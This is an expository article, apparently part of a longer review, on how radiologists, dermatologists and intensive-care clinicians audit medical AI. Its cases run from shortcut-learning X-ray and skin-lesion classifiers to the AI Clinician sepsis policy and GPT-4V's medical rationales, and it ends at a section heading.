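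Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, trained four networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The images of patients with COVID-19 came from COVIDx, a widely used compilation, and the images of patients without it came from hospitals around Valencia. The networks found 84% to 94% of the COVID-19 patients in new images from the same sources. When the researchers swapped the sources, so that the COVID-19 patients came from Valencia and the others from COVIDx, the networks found only 4% to 8% of the COVID-19 patients. Tossing a coin would have found half. This result is hard to explain unless the networks had learned to recognise the source of the images.

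Dhont and colleagues blacked out everything outside the lungs before training networks on COVIDx, but the gap between internal and external results remained, so text markers were not its main cause. They concluded that the networks were relying on overall properties of the image, such as contrast and noise. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* also found differences in sharpness and contrast between the two classes in COVIDx, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

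Judging individual cases contributed almost nothing to these discoveries. Researchers found the fault by testing on outside data, and image analysis then suggested the cause. In the Allen School's account, Janizek warned that a system can seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many.

Some shortcuts are not visible in the picture. In an extreme example from eye scans, *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes a set of 11,223 images in which every image of diabetic retinopathy came from a collection stored at a width of 1,024 pixels, and every image of the other six classes came from collections stored at 512. The rule "if the width is 1,024, diagnose diabetic retinopathy" was right for all but two images. An eye specialist could study the retinas closely without finding this, but anyone who checked where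 the files came from could find it quickly.

Testing on outside data can miss shortcuts too. Zech and colleagues pointed out that some shortcuts, such as relying on a chest drain, come from medical practice that is much the same everywhere. A model that uses one of these might do just as well at a new hospital and still be of little use to doctors.

### A radiologist reads the errors

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, and the tube shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a network that detected collapsed lungs in the NIH's X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, about the same as that of the well-known model it was based on.

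A radiologist reviewed examples of the network's false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test set for drains. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network's positive results for collapsed lung were correct 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% of the time for those without.

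The overall score looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. Those patients were in little danger, since a doctor had found and treated the problem. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, and a hospital would want a detector mainly for undiagnosed patients, so 0.77 is the relevant figure.

This radiologist contributed much more than the experts in the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies. The radiologist noticed a feature that the dataset had no column for, and knew that a drain is a treatment and that the patients without one were those at risk. But the radiologist saw the pattern only by looking at many errors together, which required knowing the right answers. A doctor reviewing decisions live would have had neither the set of errors nor the right answers.

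Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this method error auditing and propose it as one of three ways to find hidden subgroups. The auditor looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, so they don't have to guess in advance which groups matter. But the auditor has to recognise the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors for anyone to notice.

In another method, schema completion, an expert lists the clinically important subgroups before anyone looks at the model's output, and someone labels the test set accordingly. The researchers tried this on a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. The detector missed about 12 of the 643 fractures, and about seven of those were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.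 The method covers only the subgroups on the expert's list, which new treatments can make out of date. Labelling every combination of age, diagnosis and appearance is impractical.

*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* also compared results across known categories. It found that mammography models were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age.

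The last method is to let an algorithm search for subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the network's internal description of each test image, grouped similar images into clusters and compared the clusters' error rates. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in a high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. Someone comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference. The same method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. A network's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, and the clusters barely separated those patients from the rest (12% of one cluster and 8% of the other).

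*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering may fail. Training encourages a network to discard variation that doesn't matter for its task, so an unusual scanner setting may harm its predictions while leaving little trace in the features that the algorithm clusters. Finding the groups also matters for repair. As *Beyond Metadata* explains, training methods that protect the worst-served group generally assume that somebody has already defined the groups or can at least approximate them.

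Drains still affect newer models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite a study of six models trained on images paired with text. All six did better on X-rays with drains. Pedersen and colleagues themselves trained simple classifiers on the internal features of one of these models, MedCLIP, and got an AUC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without.

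That gap is much smaller than the one from 2019, but the drain labels make it hard to interpret. For patients without a collapsed lung, the labels came from another network, which reported drains in 46% of these patients, a figure that seems high. Pedersen and colleagues examined five images by eye and found that three labelled "no drain" did show one. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but wrong labels mix images with and without drains and could hide a larger gap. They also found an X-ray of a skull that the dataset listed with lung diseases.

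### Dermatologists compare altered images

A difference in AUC doesn't prove that a model relies on drains. Collapsed lungs without a drain may also be smaller, or harder to see for some other reason. A more direct test would be to erase only the drain from an X-ray and see whether the score falls. But someone would have to suspect the drain already to try this test.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used a method that doesn't require reviewers to suspect a particular feature in advance. A generative model altered photographs of skin lesions until a classifier changed its answer, and dermatologists described what had changed in the altered photographs, which are called counterfactual images. The final version of the study appeared as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by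 leveraging generative AI* (2023).

The team audited five classifiers designed to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), and two were academic models, DeepDerm and an early version of ModelDerm. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller remake of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. All five did poorly on 282 lesions from Stanford's clinics, which covered varied skin tones and were not in any classifier's training data. This external test had already shown that something was wrong with the classifiers, but not which features they were relying on.

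The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two collections, one of ordinary photographs and one of dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for image x, from 0 for benign to 1 for malignant. The researchers divided the scores into ten equal bins, numbered c = 0 to 9, and trained the generator G to satisfy three conditions:

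- G(x, c) looks like a real image. A second network tries to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
- f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05, so the altered image gets a score near the middle of the requested bin.
- G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x, where c is the original image's own bin. The generator must be able to turn an altered image back into the original, which discourages it from changing more than it needs to.

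Each original image then yielded a more benign and a more malignant version of the same lesion. The researchers discarded pairs in which both images fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold, and the dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws. An original image stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. The team used 192 originals, for a total of 960 pairs.

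Two board-certified dermatologists judged the pairs independently, without knowing which version was which or which classifier it came from. They first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and then recorded every difference they could see. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into a menu for the later pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours. The researchers counted how often each feature differed and in which direction.

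The table gives the main features. The assessments in the last column draw on the dermatological literature and the opinions of two dermatologists.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sound |
| Irregular network of pigment | Towards melanoma in three classifiers | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Sound |
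| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards melanoma, mainly in SIIM-ISIC | Sound |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Either way, depending on the classifier | Debatable: may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in photographs | Debatable: may indicate where on the body the lesion is |
| Visible skin grooves | Towards benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | Debatable: may reflect age or location |
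| Pinker image | Either way, depending on the classifier | Almost certainly unsound |

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, so all five relied heavily on a feature that dermatologists also use. But each also used features that no guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes. Hair was one of these features. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) quotes Roxana Daneshjou, a senior member of the team, as saying that a classifier could learn to associate hair with melanoma if many of the confirmed melanomas in its training set happened to be on hairy skin.

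### What the original image would not reveal

Suppose a dermatologist sees a photograph of a dark, multicoloured lesion on pinkish skin, which a classifier has correctly labelled "melanoma". The lesion's colour justifies the diagnosis, so the dermatologist has no reason to look for another explanation. But the classifier could have based the same label on the skin's pink tint.

The two images in an altered pair show the same lesion but get different answers from the classifier, so the dermatologist only has to spot what changed. Heatmaps, which other researchers have tested on clinicians, would be less useful here. They show which areas of an image influenced the classifier, but pigment, colour variety and a blue-white veil can all occupy the same area, and a pink tint covers the whole image.

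The altered images also help distinguish between kinds of mistakes a classifier makes. Scanoma labelled one harmless lesion a melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, which is a poor reason. It also mislabelled another harmless lesion because of dark pigment and an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team found that lesion worrying too and would have biopsied it. Someone who saw only the two wrong labels would have counted them as the same kind of error.

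Agreement with the dermatologists was a poor indicator of accuracy. Scanoma's output best matched the dermatologists' judgments of which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers predicted the diagnosis more accurately.

### Whether generated images can mislead

The dermatologists had to infer the classifier's reasons from images that a second network had altered to change the classifier's prediction, and those images could be misleading. A flipped prediction proves that the changes flipped it together, but not that each visible change contributed. The second network might add hair because hair often appears on harmless lesions, while the prediction actually flips because of a faint change in texture that nobody notices.

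DeGrave and colleagues adapted an earlier method in which a second network compared generated images with real images that had received the same score from the classifier. This encouraged the generator to copy anything typical of those real images, including features that the classifier ignored. To avoid this, they had the second network compare generated images with real images of every kind. They also retrained some of the generators from scratch and found that the same features changed.

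The researchers' best evidence comes from a test of colour, which image software can shift precisely without a generator. They made all 20,260 dermoscopic images pinker by a fixed amount and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm's scores moved towards benign and Scanoma's towards melanoma, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied, which confirms the finding on colour. The researchers had no equally reliable way to add or remove most other features, such as pigment networks, so the findings on those depend more on the generator.

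*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones. This realism makes the images easier to interpret but no more faithful to the original model, and *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* lists fidelity as a separate requirement.

A feature can appear often in the audit's counts because the classifier is sensitive to it, but also because it is easy for the generator to draw or for dermatologists to see. A subtle change could rank low even if it has a large effect on the score. Dermatologists can also record only what they notice and can describe, so the method may miss patterns that influence a classifier but have no medical name.

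*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a method at Google that also combines generated images with review by experts from several disciplines. *RoentMod* (2025) applies the idea to chest X-rays by adding signs of a chosen disease to an existing image. Many publicly available models, including foundation models that developers adapt to many tasks, turned out to use signs of one disease as a shortcut for identifying another. Adding the edited images to the training data removed this shortcut.

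The skin-lesion audit also found that darker skin around the lesion in ordinary photographs shifted all five classifiers' predictions towards melanoma, most noticeably for SIIM-ISIC, which had trained only on light skin. The altered images could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to shadows and camera settings, because the generator can change these together. Both explanations are worrying, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need photographs of patients with different skin tones under controlled lighting.

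## Clinicians inspect a sepsis treatment policy patient by patient

A biopsy can settle whether a skin-lesion classifier was right. A program that recommends treatment is harder to check, because when its recommendation differs from what the doctors did, the record doesn't show how the patient would have done under it. This problem led to a long argument about the AI Clinician, a program from Imperial College London that recommends drug doses for sepsis.

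Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection, and it can lower blood pressure dangerously. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional treatment, in which doctors aim for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. They first give intravenous fluids and then, if the pressure stays low, add vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much of either can harm the patient, and doctors still disagree about the right balance.

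### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the sequence of choices that earns the highest total reward. Their data came from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care database. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. They then clustered similar steps into 750 groups, called states. They also sorted the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, from none to high, giving 25 possible combinations, or actions.

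For each state and action, the program counted how often patients moved to each of the other states. These counts became a transition model, which gives the chance that, for example, a patient in state 517 who gets action 8 will be in state 90 four hours later. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The program then worked out the policy, a rule that assigns one action to each state, with the highest expected reward. In each state, it could choose only actions that doctors had taken there at least five times.

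A policy's value is the average reward expected if patients were treated under it. A value of V means that roughly (100 + V) ÷ 200 of patients survive, ignoring a small discount that the researchers applied to later rewards. They tested the AI Clinician's policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, using survival to discharge because those records had no 90-day outcomes. The median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' own treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy, or about 78% and 92% survival. The policy would have put patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, and would have given less fluid on average.

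### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Like a classifier's accuracy, the figure of 84.5 is a single score for the whole policy, but it is a much less direct measure because the AI Clinician had not treated any patients. The researchers used off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from the records of patients whose doctors followed their own judgement.

Their version, weighted importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Each patient's weight w is the product, over all steps, of

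probability that the policy takes the recorded action ÷ probability that doctors take it,

and the estimated value is ΣwᵢRᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ, where Rᵢ is the reward for patient i. The AI Clinician names only one action per state, so a single disagreement would have reduced a patient's weight to zero. To avoid this, the researchers assumed that it would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and take one of the other 24 actions the rest of the time. Even so, if doctors chose two actions equally often, the recommended one multiplies the weight by about 2,400 times as much as any other. A patient whose doctors disagreed with the policy more than once or twice hardly counts.

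The method also assumes that the recorded states include everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the outcome. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) show how the estimate can go wrong otherwise, using an imaginary database of 500 healthy and 500 sick patients that doesn't record who is sick. Doctors treat 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Treatment cuts the death rate of the sick from 60% to 30%, while 4% of the healthy die either way. Of the 500 untreated patients, 450 are healthy, and 48 die. Off-policy evaluation would therefore estimate a death rate of 9.6% for a policy of never treating anyone, compared with 18.5% under the doctors, when the policy's true death rate is 32%.

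The AI Clinician's states included many signs of how ill a patient was, but no database records everything a doctor notices at the bedside. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of programs that simulate patients, warns that doctors' habits, hospital practice and the choice of whom to treat all confound such records. For the 2018 paper, researchers built 500 versions of the model and, for comparison, estimated the value of giving no drugs at all. In most versions, that policy scored higher than the doctors' treatment, which was a sign of trouble.

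### An argument over one patient

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, focused on this result because it makes no sense that patients with sepsis would do better on average without treatment. They rebuilt the model from its published description, using 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. Their version also scored well. But when they plotted its recommendations for one patient, it recommended no treatment between about hour 20 and hour 35, even though the patient's blood pressure was often below 65 mmHg.

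Jeter and colleagues blamed the scoring method. When very sick patients die despite good care, the deaths lower the doctors' score. If a policy would have treated those patients differently, they get almost no weight in its score, so their deaths barely affect it. A policy could therefore score well by differing from doctors in the hardest cases. Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within one step, and the summary may then show a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor for no apparent reason.

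The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They called the patient "cherry-picked" and said the recommendations came from a different model, trained on a small and unusual part of their data. The patient was also unusual. The doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, probably for a reason the plot did not show. The developers accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse, and stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for use with patients.

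They were right about the patient, because one example from a rebuilt model is weak evidence about the original and nobody had checked the patient's notes. Their defence of the score is weaker. They explained that the no-drug policy scored well because the method, in effect, evaluated it only on the healthiest patients, those who had needed no drugs. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. But this shows only that it did not benefit from that particular selection, and its score could still depend on another unrepresentative group of patients.

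The developers also agreed that their analysis of which measurements mattered most did not explain recommendations for individual patients. To settle the argument, someone had to choose patients by a stated rule, read their notes and examine what the original model recommended for each of them.

### Two rules for choosing patients

In 2020, Ji and colleagues reviewed the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment policy, patient by patient. The team, which included a physician, Sanjat Kanjilal, rebuilt the policy using the developers' published code on 20,090 admissions. They could not read thousands of records, and a random sample would mostly have contained unremarkable recommendations. So they looked for the model's most surprising outputs, reasoning that a flaw in the study's design would be most visible there.

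Their first rule picks out surprisingly aggressive treatment. They found 15 states, out of 750, in which doctors had taken the policy's recommended action at most 1% of the time. For the ten rarest recommendations, they compared the policy's dose with the doctors' most common dose and chose a state where the policy recommended far more of both drugs.

The second rule picks out surprisingly good predicted outcomes. The researchers ran five simulations for every patient in the test set, starting from the patient's first recorded state. At each step, the policy chose an action and the transition model drew the next state at random according to its probabilities. Each simulation ended when it reached survival or death, or after 20 steps. The researchers subtracted the patient's actual reward from the average simulated reward, then averaged these differences over patients who started in the same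 state. From the states with the largest differences, they chose one in which the real outcome was death and every simulated patient survived.

For one patient from each group, they compared the simulated courses with the actual measurements and treatments and read all the clinical notes. The notes mattered because the model had never used them and they contained the diagnosis, the doctors' reasoning and the events after the recorded window.

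### A heart operation and a lung cancer

The first patient entered intensive care after a coronary bypass operation. Her doctors gave her fluids and vasopressors about eight hours into her stay, then cut back as she recovered. Within a day she was awake and breathing without a ventilator. She had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors gave her diuretics to remove the excess. She went home in good condition five days after the operation.

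The simulations began 20 hours into her stay, when her measurements were mostly normal apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. Doctors most often gave patients in this state 30 ml of fluid over four hours, barely enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors had chosen that treatment only 6 of the 632 times the state occurred in the training data. Ji and colleagues judged that it was unnecessary and would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs.

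The simulated courses were odd in other ways. In two of the five, the patient left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, and in most she was still on the drug when she left. Doctors would normally wean a patient off vasopressors and monitor her before discharging her from intensive care. The drug also seemed to have little effect in the simulations. Vasopressors act within half an hour, and the patient's blood pressure had risen by the next step after her real dose. In one simulation she received a much higher dose, 0.675 micrograms, between hours 32 and 36, but her blood pressure did not rise until hours 40 to 44.

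The second patient was a man who had collapsed. Doctors found a large amount of fluid around his right lung, pneumonia, and a mass that turned out to be stage IIIA lung cancer. They drained more than a litre of fluid and began to reduce his vasopressors 44 hours into the recorded period. But he still needed chemotherapy for the cancer, which would have been hard on him. Twelve days after the recorded period ended, he, his family and his doctors decided on comfort care only, and he died soon afterwards.

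All five simulations predicted that he would be alive after 90 days. The policy achieved this by restricting fluids and vasopressors, which would not help with lung cancer. Two of the simulated stays ended after four hours and another after twelve, although the average stay in intensive care is 3.3 days.

The four-hour stays are stronger evidence of a fault than the prediction of survival, because no patient this ill leaves intensive care after four hours, whatever the diagnosis. Even a good model will predict survival for some patients who die, and the second rule searches for exactly those patients. This man's cancer was also missing from the model's inputs, so the model could not have distinguished him from a similar patient with only pneumonia.

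### From two patients to the whole database

Ji and colleagues accepted that two patients could not prove the model was flawed. They used these cases to form three questions they could answer with all the data.

The researchers first investigated why simulated stays ended so early. To find out whether the policy or the transition model was responsible, they simulated stays in which patients received the treatments doctors usually gave. If the transition model was good, these stays should have been about as long as the real ones, but short stays were much more common in the simulations. The lengths of the real stays followed a rough bell shape, apart from a large group at the 20-step limit, while the number of simulated stays fell steadily with length.

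The cause was how the developers' code cut off the records. It kept at most 20 steps per patient, or 80 hours, slightly more than the paper describes. If a patient was still in intensive care at that point, the code added an artificial final step straight to survival or death at 90 days. The program treated this step the same as leaving intensive care. The model also had no record of how long a patient had been there, so it could not learn that these exits happened only at the end and spread them over all the earlier steps.

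If 100 patients all stay for exactly 20 steps, the data contain 2,000 steps, 100 of which end in an exit, so the model gives every step a 5% chance of being the last. In a simulation of 100 patients, about 5 will leave after the first four-hour step and 23 within five steps. Others will stay far longer than 20 steps, and the average stay will still be 20 steps.

This is why the developers had missed the problem. In their 2019 reply, they defended the transition model with 2.5 million simulated stays, which averaged 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42 in the data. The predicted death rate of 22.47% also nearly matched the real rate of 22.5%. Ji and colleagues note that the distribution of lengths clearly shows the mismatch, but the average may not. Plotting that distribution requires no medical training, but the implausible four-hour stays gave the team a reason to do it.

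The second question was why the policy tended to recommend high vasopressor doses. In the first patient's state, all six patients who had received the recommended treatment survived, as did 148 of the 161 who had received the most common one. The program ignores sample size, so it chose the treatment with the higher survival rate. But if both treatments had a 92% survival rate, six patients in a row would survive about 60% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the aggressive treatment was better.

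The same thing had happened in many other states. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where doctors had chosen the policy's recommended action least often. On average, doctors had chosen it 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state, and had chosen the most common action 35.7% of the time. In 99 of these states, the most common action included no vasopressor. The policy recommended one in 87 of them, and in 49 the dose was in the upper half of the range. These states made up 26.2% of steps in the training data.

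This also undercuts the developers' reply that the AI Clinician does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never took. They based that claim on the 513 of 750 states in which its choice matched more than 5% of recorded decisions. In the other 237 states it did not, and the minimum of five examples was too low to prevent choices based on luck. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) explains that some later methods address this by lowering the estimated value of rarely recorded actions, and others by keeping the policy close to what doctors did.

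The third question was why simulated patients went home on vasopressors. Of the 8,271 training records that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% had a vasopressor in the last step, compared with 52.8% of simulated patients with the same outcome, 31.2% of whom were on a large dose. The policy must account for part of the gap, because it prescribes vasopressors more often than doctors do. But the transition model also treated leaving on the drug as a good result, and Ji and colleagues suggest two reasons. Each four-hour step recorded the highest dose, so a patient who needed the drug briefly and then recovered would appear to have left on it, much as Jeter and colleagues had warned. Cutting off the records would also have added patients who had not yet left. However, only 10.3% of the survivors with shortened records were on a vasopressor at the end, so neither explanation accounts for the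 full 52.8%.

The reviewers also suspected that the model needed data on operations and on conditions such as cancer, which affect both treatment and outcome, but the study did not test this. They did not correct the cut-off and retrain the model either, so the study shows that the faults existed but not how much better the policy would be without them.

### Which records a score depends on

In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) start from the score and look for the records it depends on most, whereas trajectory inspection starts from a model's strange outputs. They tested a different policy from the AI Clinician's, on a different selection of patients from the same database.

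Their unit is a transition, a single step in which a patient in one state receives a treatment and ends up in another state. Let v be the estimated value of a policy, and v₋ⱼ the estimate after removing transition j from the data. The influence of the transition is

Iⱼ = v₋ⱼ − v,

and dividing its size by the size of v gives the change as a percentage. The researchers flag every transition that changes the estimate by more than 5% and show it to an expert, who judges whether it is typical of how such patients respond. If it isn't, they can correct or remove it, limit the conclusion to patients whose estimates don't depend on it, or reject the score altogether.

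Recalculating the score thousands of times would take too long, so most of the paper derives faster exact formulas. For weighted importance sampling, the method used to score the AI Clinician, the unit is a whole patient, and the influence is

Iⱼ = wⱼ(v − Rⱼ) ÷ (W − wⱼ),

where W is the sum of all the weights. If a patient with 10% of the total weight died, and the estimated value was 84.5, removing that patient would raise the estimate by 20.5 points. The formula would therefore reveal a score that rested on a handful of patients.

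For the main test, the researchers estimated the value of a treatment from similar patients who received it. A transition strongly influences this estimate if it matches the policy, has few similar cases around it and leads to an unusual result. The researchers first tried flagging influential transitions in simulated cancer patients, for whom they knew the policy's true value. With plenty of data, the check flagged nothing and the estimate was within 1% of the truth. When a few extreme patients distorted the estimate by 23%, the check flagged those patients. It also flagged several transitions when the estimate was off by only 8%, but these were typical responses that a doctor would have approved.

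The real data came from MIMIC-III patients with repeated low blood pressure. The researchers used 346 stays to build a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it. The policy chose among 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, recommending the one doctors had used most often for the 50 most similar patients. The reward depended on the patient's blood pressure at the next step rather than on survival.

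Six transitions passed the 5% threshold, and one of them changed the estimated value by 29%. In that transition, a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply and nobody treated it. An intensive-care specialist who worked with the team looked at the steps before and after, and saw that the patient was alert, was producing a normal amount of urine and had otherwise stable blood pressure. The specialist concluded that the reading was probably a measurement error or a brief, unimportant dip. The researchers replaced it with the patient's last normal value, 80 mmHg, and repeated the analysis, which no longer flagged the transition.

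In another of the six, the patient's consciousness and blood pressure suddenly worsened, but treatment appeared only in the following step. The specialist attributed this to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, this transition also dropped below the threshold.

Both interpretations are sensible, but the repeated analysis does not confirm them. Replacing an extreme value with an ordinary one will usually make a transition less influential, whether or not the original was an error. If the dip in pressure was real, the correction removed a true observation. Only outside evidence, such as the monitor's log, could have shown whether it was real. The analysis does show that a score based on nearly 7,000 transitions depended heavily on one doubtful measurement.

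The specialist had to review only six of the 6,863 transitions. An expert who reviewed 200 chosen at random would have had a 3% chance of seeing the one with 29% influence and a 16% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

Influence analysis can still miss a fault spread over many records. In the imaginary database where never treating anyone looked best, the wrong answer came from all 500 untreated patients together, so removing any one of them would hardly change it. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate can fail in ways their method does not detect.

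### Testing hazards that experts name in advance

The AI Clinician's developers later used clinical expertise in a third way, in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They defined four hazardous decisions from expert opinion and the medical literature, then counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made them at 984,269 points in the MIMIC-III records. Two of the hazards were failures to treat low blood pressure. The others were giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure and giving the maximum fluid dose to one who already had too much fluid.

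This tested the complaint by Jeter and colleagues on the whole database. Blood pressure was below 55 mmHg at 29,089 points, and at 53.7% of these the doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid. The AI Clinician did so significantly less often. One patient left untreated was therefore poor evidence that it treated low pressure worse than doctors did. But the complaint had some basis, because the published totals imply that the original AI Clinician still left pressure this low untreated more than 40% of the time. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable, since doctors were more likely to tolerate low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

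Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. Doctors had made 21,489 such decisions, the original policy would have made 20,079, and the retrained policy 18,929. The estimated values were 0 for the doctors, 99.5 for the original policy and 90 for the retrained policy, whose score included the penalties. These values are hard to believe. If the rewards were still +100 for survival and −100 for death, they would mean that almost nobody would die under the original policy and that half the doctors' patients died, whereas 18.9% of the MIMIC-III patients in the 2018 data died within 90 days.

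A list of hazards also covers only those the experts thought to include. The policy's recommended treatment for the bypass patient would have passed all four tests. Her vasopressor dose of 0.13 was far below the maximum category, which starts at 0.65, and 848 ml over four hours is 212 ml an hour, under the limit of 240. Ji and colleagues found that recommendation because it was rare, without having to define a dangerous dose beforehand.

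In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) audited two newer sepsis models by changing a patient's measurements and checking whether the recommended dose moved in the direction treatment guidelines support. One model lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate is a sign that the patient is getting worse. Ren and Liao link this to records of dying patients whose doctors withdrew treatment to keep them comfortable. A model that imitates those records can score well on standard measures because it matches what the doctors did. The AI Clinician's developers had tried to exclude such patients, but their rule covered only those who died within 24 hours of the end of the recorded period.

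All of these checks used past records. The reviewers who read about the man with lung cancer knew his diagnosis and how he had died, but a doctor at his bedside in the first few hours would have known neither. In an earlier study, off-duty doctors had reviewed the program's output on batches of patient data. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, a trial registry entry, describes a new study that would run the program in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units and show how doctors respond to its advice. In early 2026, the registry still listed the new study as not yet enrolling.

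## Physicians grade the reasons behind a vision-language model's correct answers

The AI Clinician recommended doses without giving reasons, so its reviewers had to infer them. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, writes out its reasons when asked. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) had physicians grade the reasons that GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, gave for its answers to a medical quiz.

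Newer models have replaced GPT-4V, but the study is still useful because the physicians graded the right answers as well as the wrong ones. By contrast, *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) tested DeepSeek R1 on 100 exam questions and concentrated on its reasoning in the seven it got wrong, which can't reveal right answers reached for wrong reasons.

Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4V on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) Image Challenge, which pairs medical images with a question and five possible answers. They told GPT-4V to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer, in separate sections. Nine physicians from different specialties answered the questions in their own fields, first from memory and then with references such as internet searches. They then graded each section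 of GPT-4V's response as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and explained any fault.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory, not significantly different from GPT-4V, and 95.2% with references. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers had a fault in at least one section of the rationale. The image description was faulty in 27.2% of them, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. These percentages imply that about 60 of its 169 correct answers had a flawed rationale, so about 109 of the 207 responses (53%) had both a correct answer and a sound rationale. Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' reasons, so there is no human figure for comparison.

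### A right answer about a pupil

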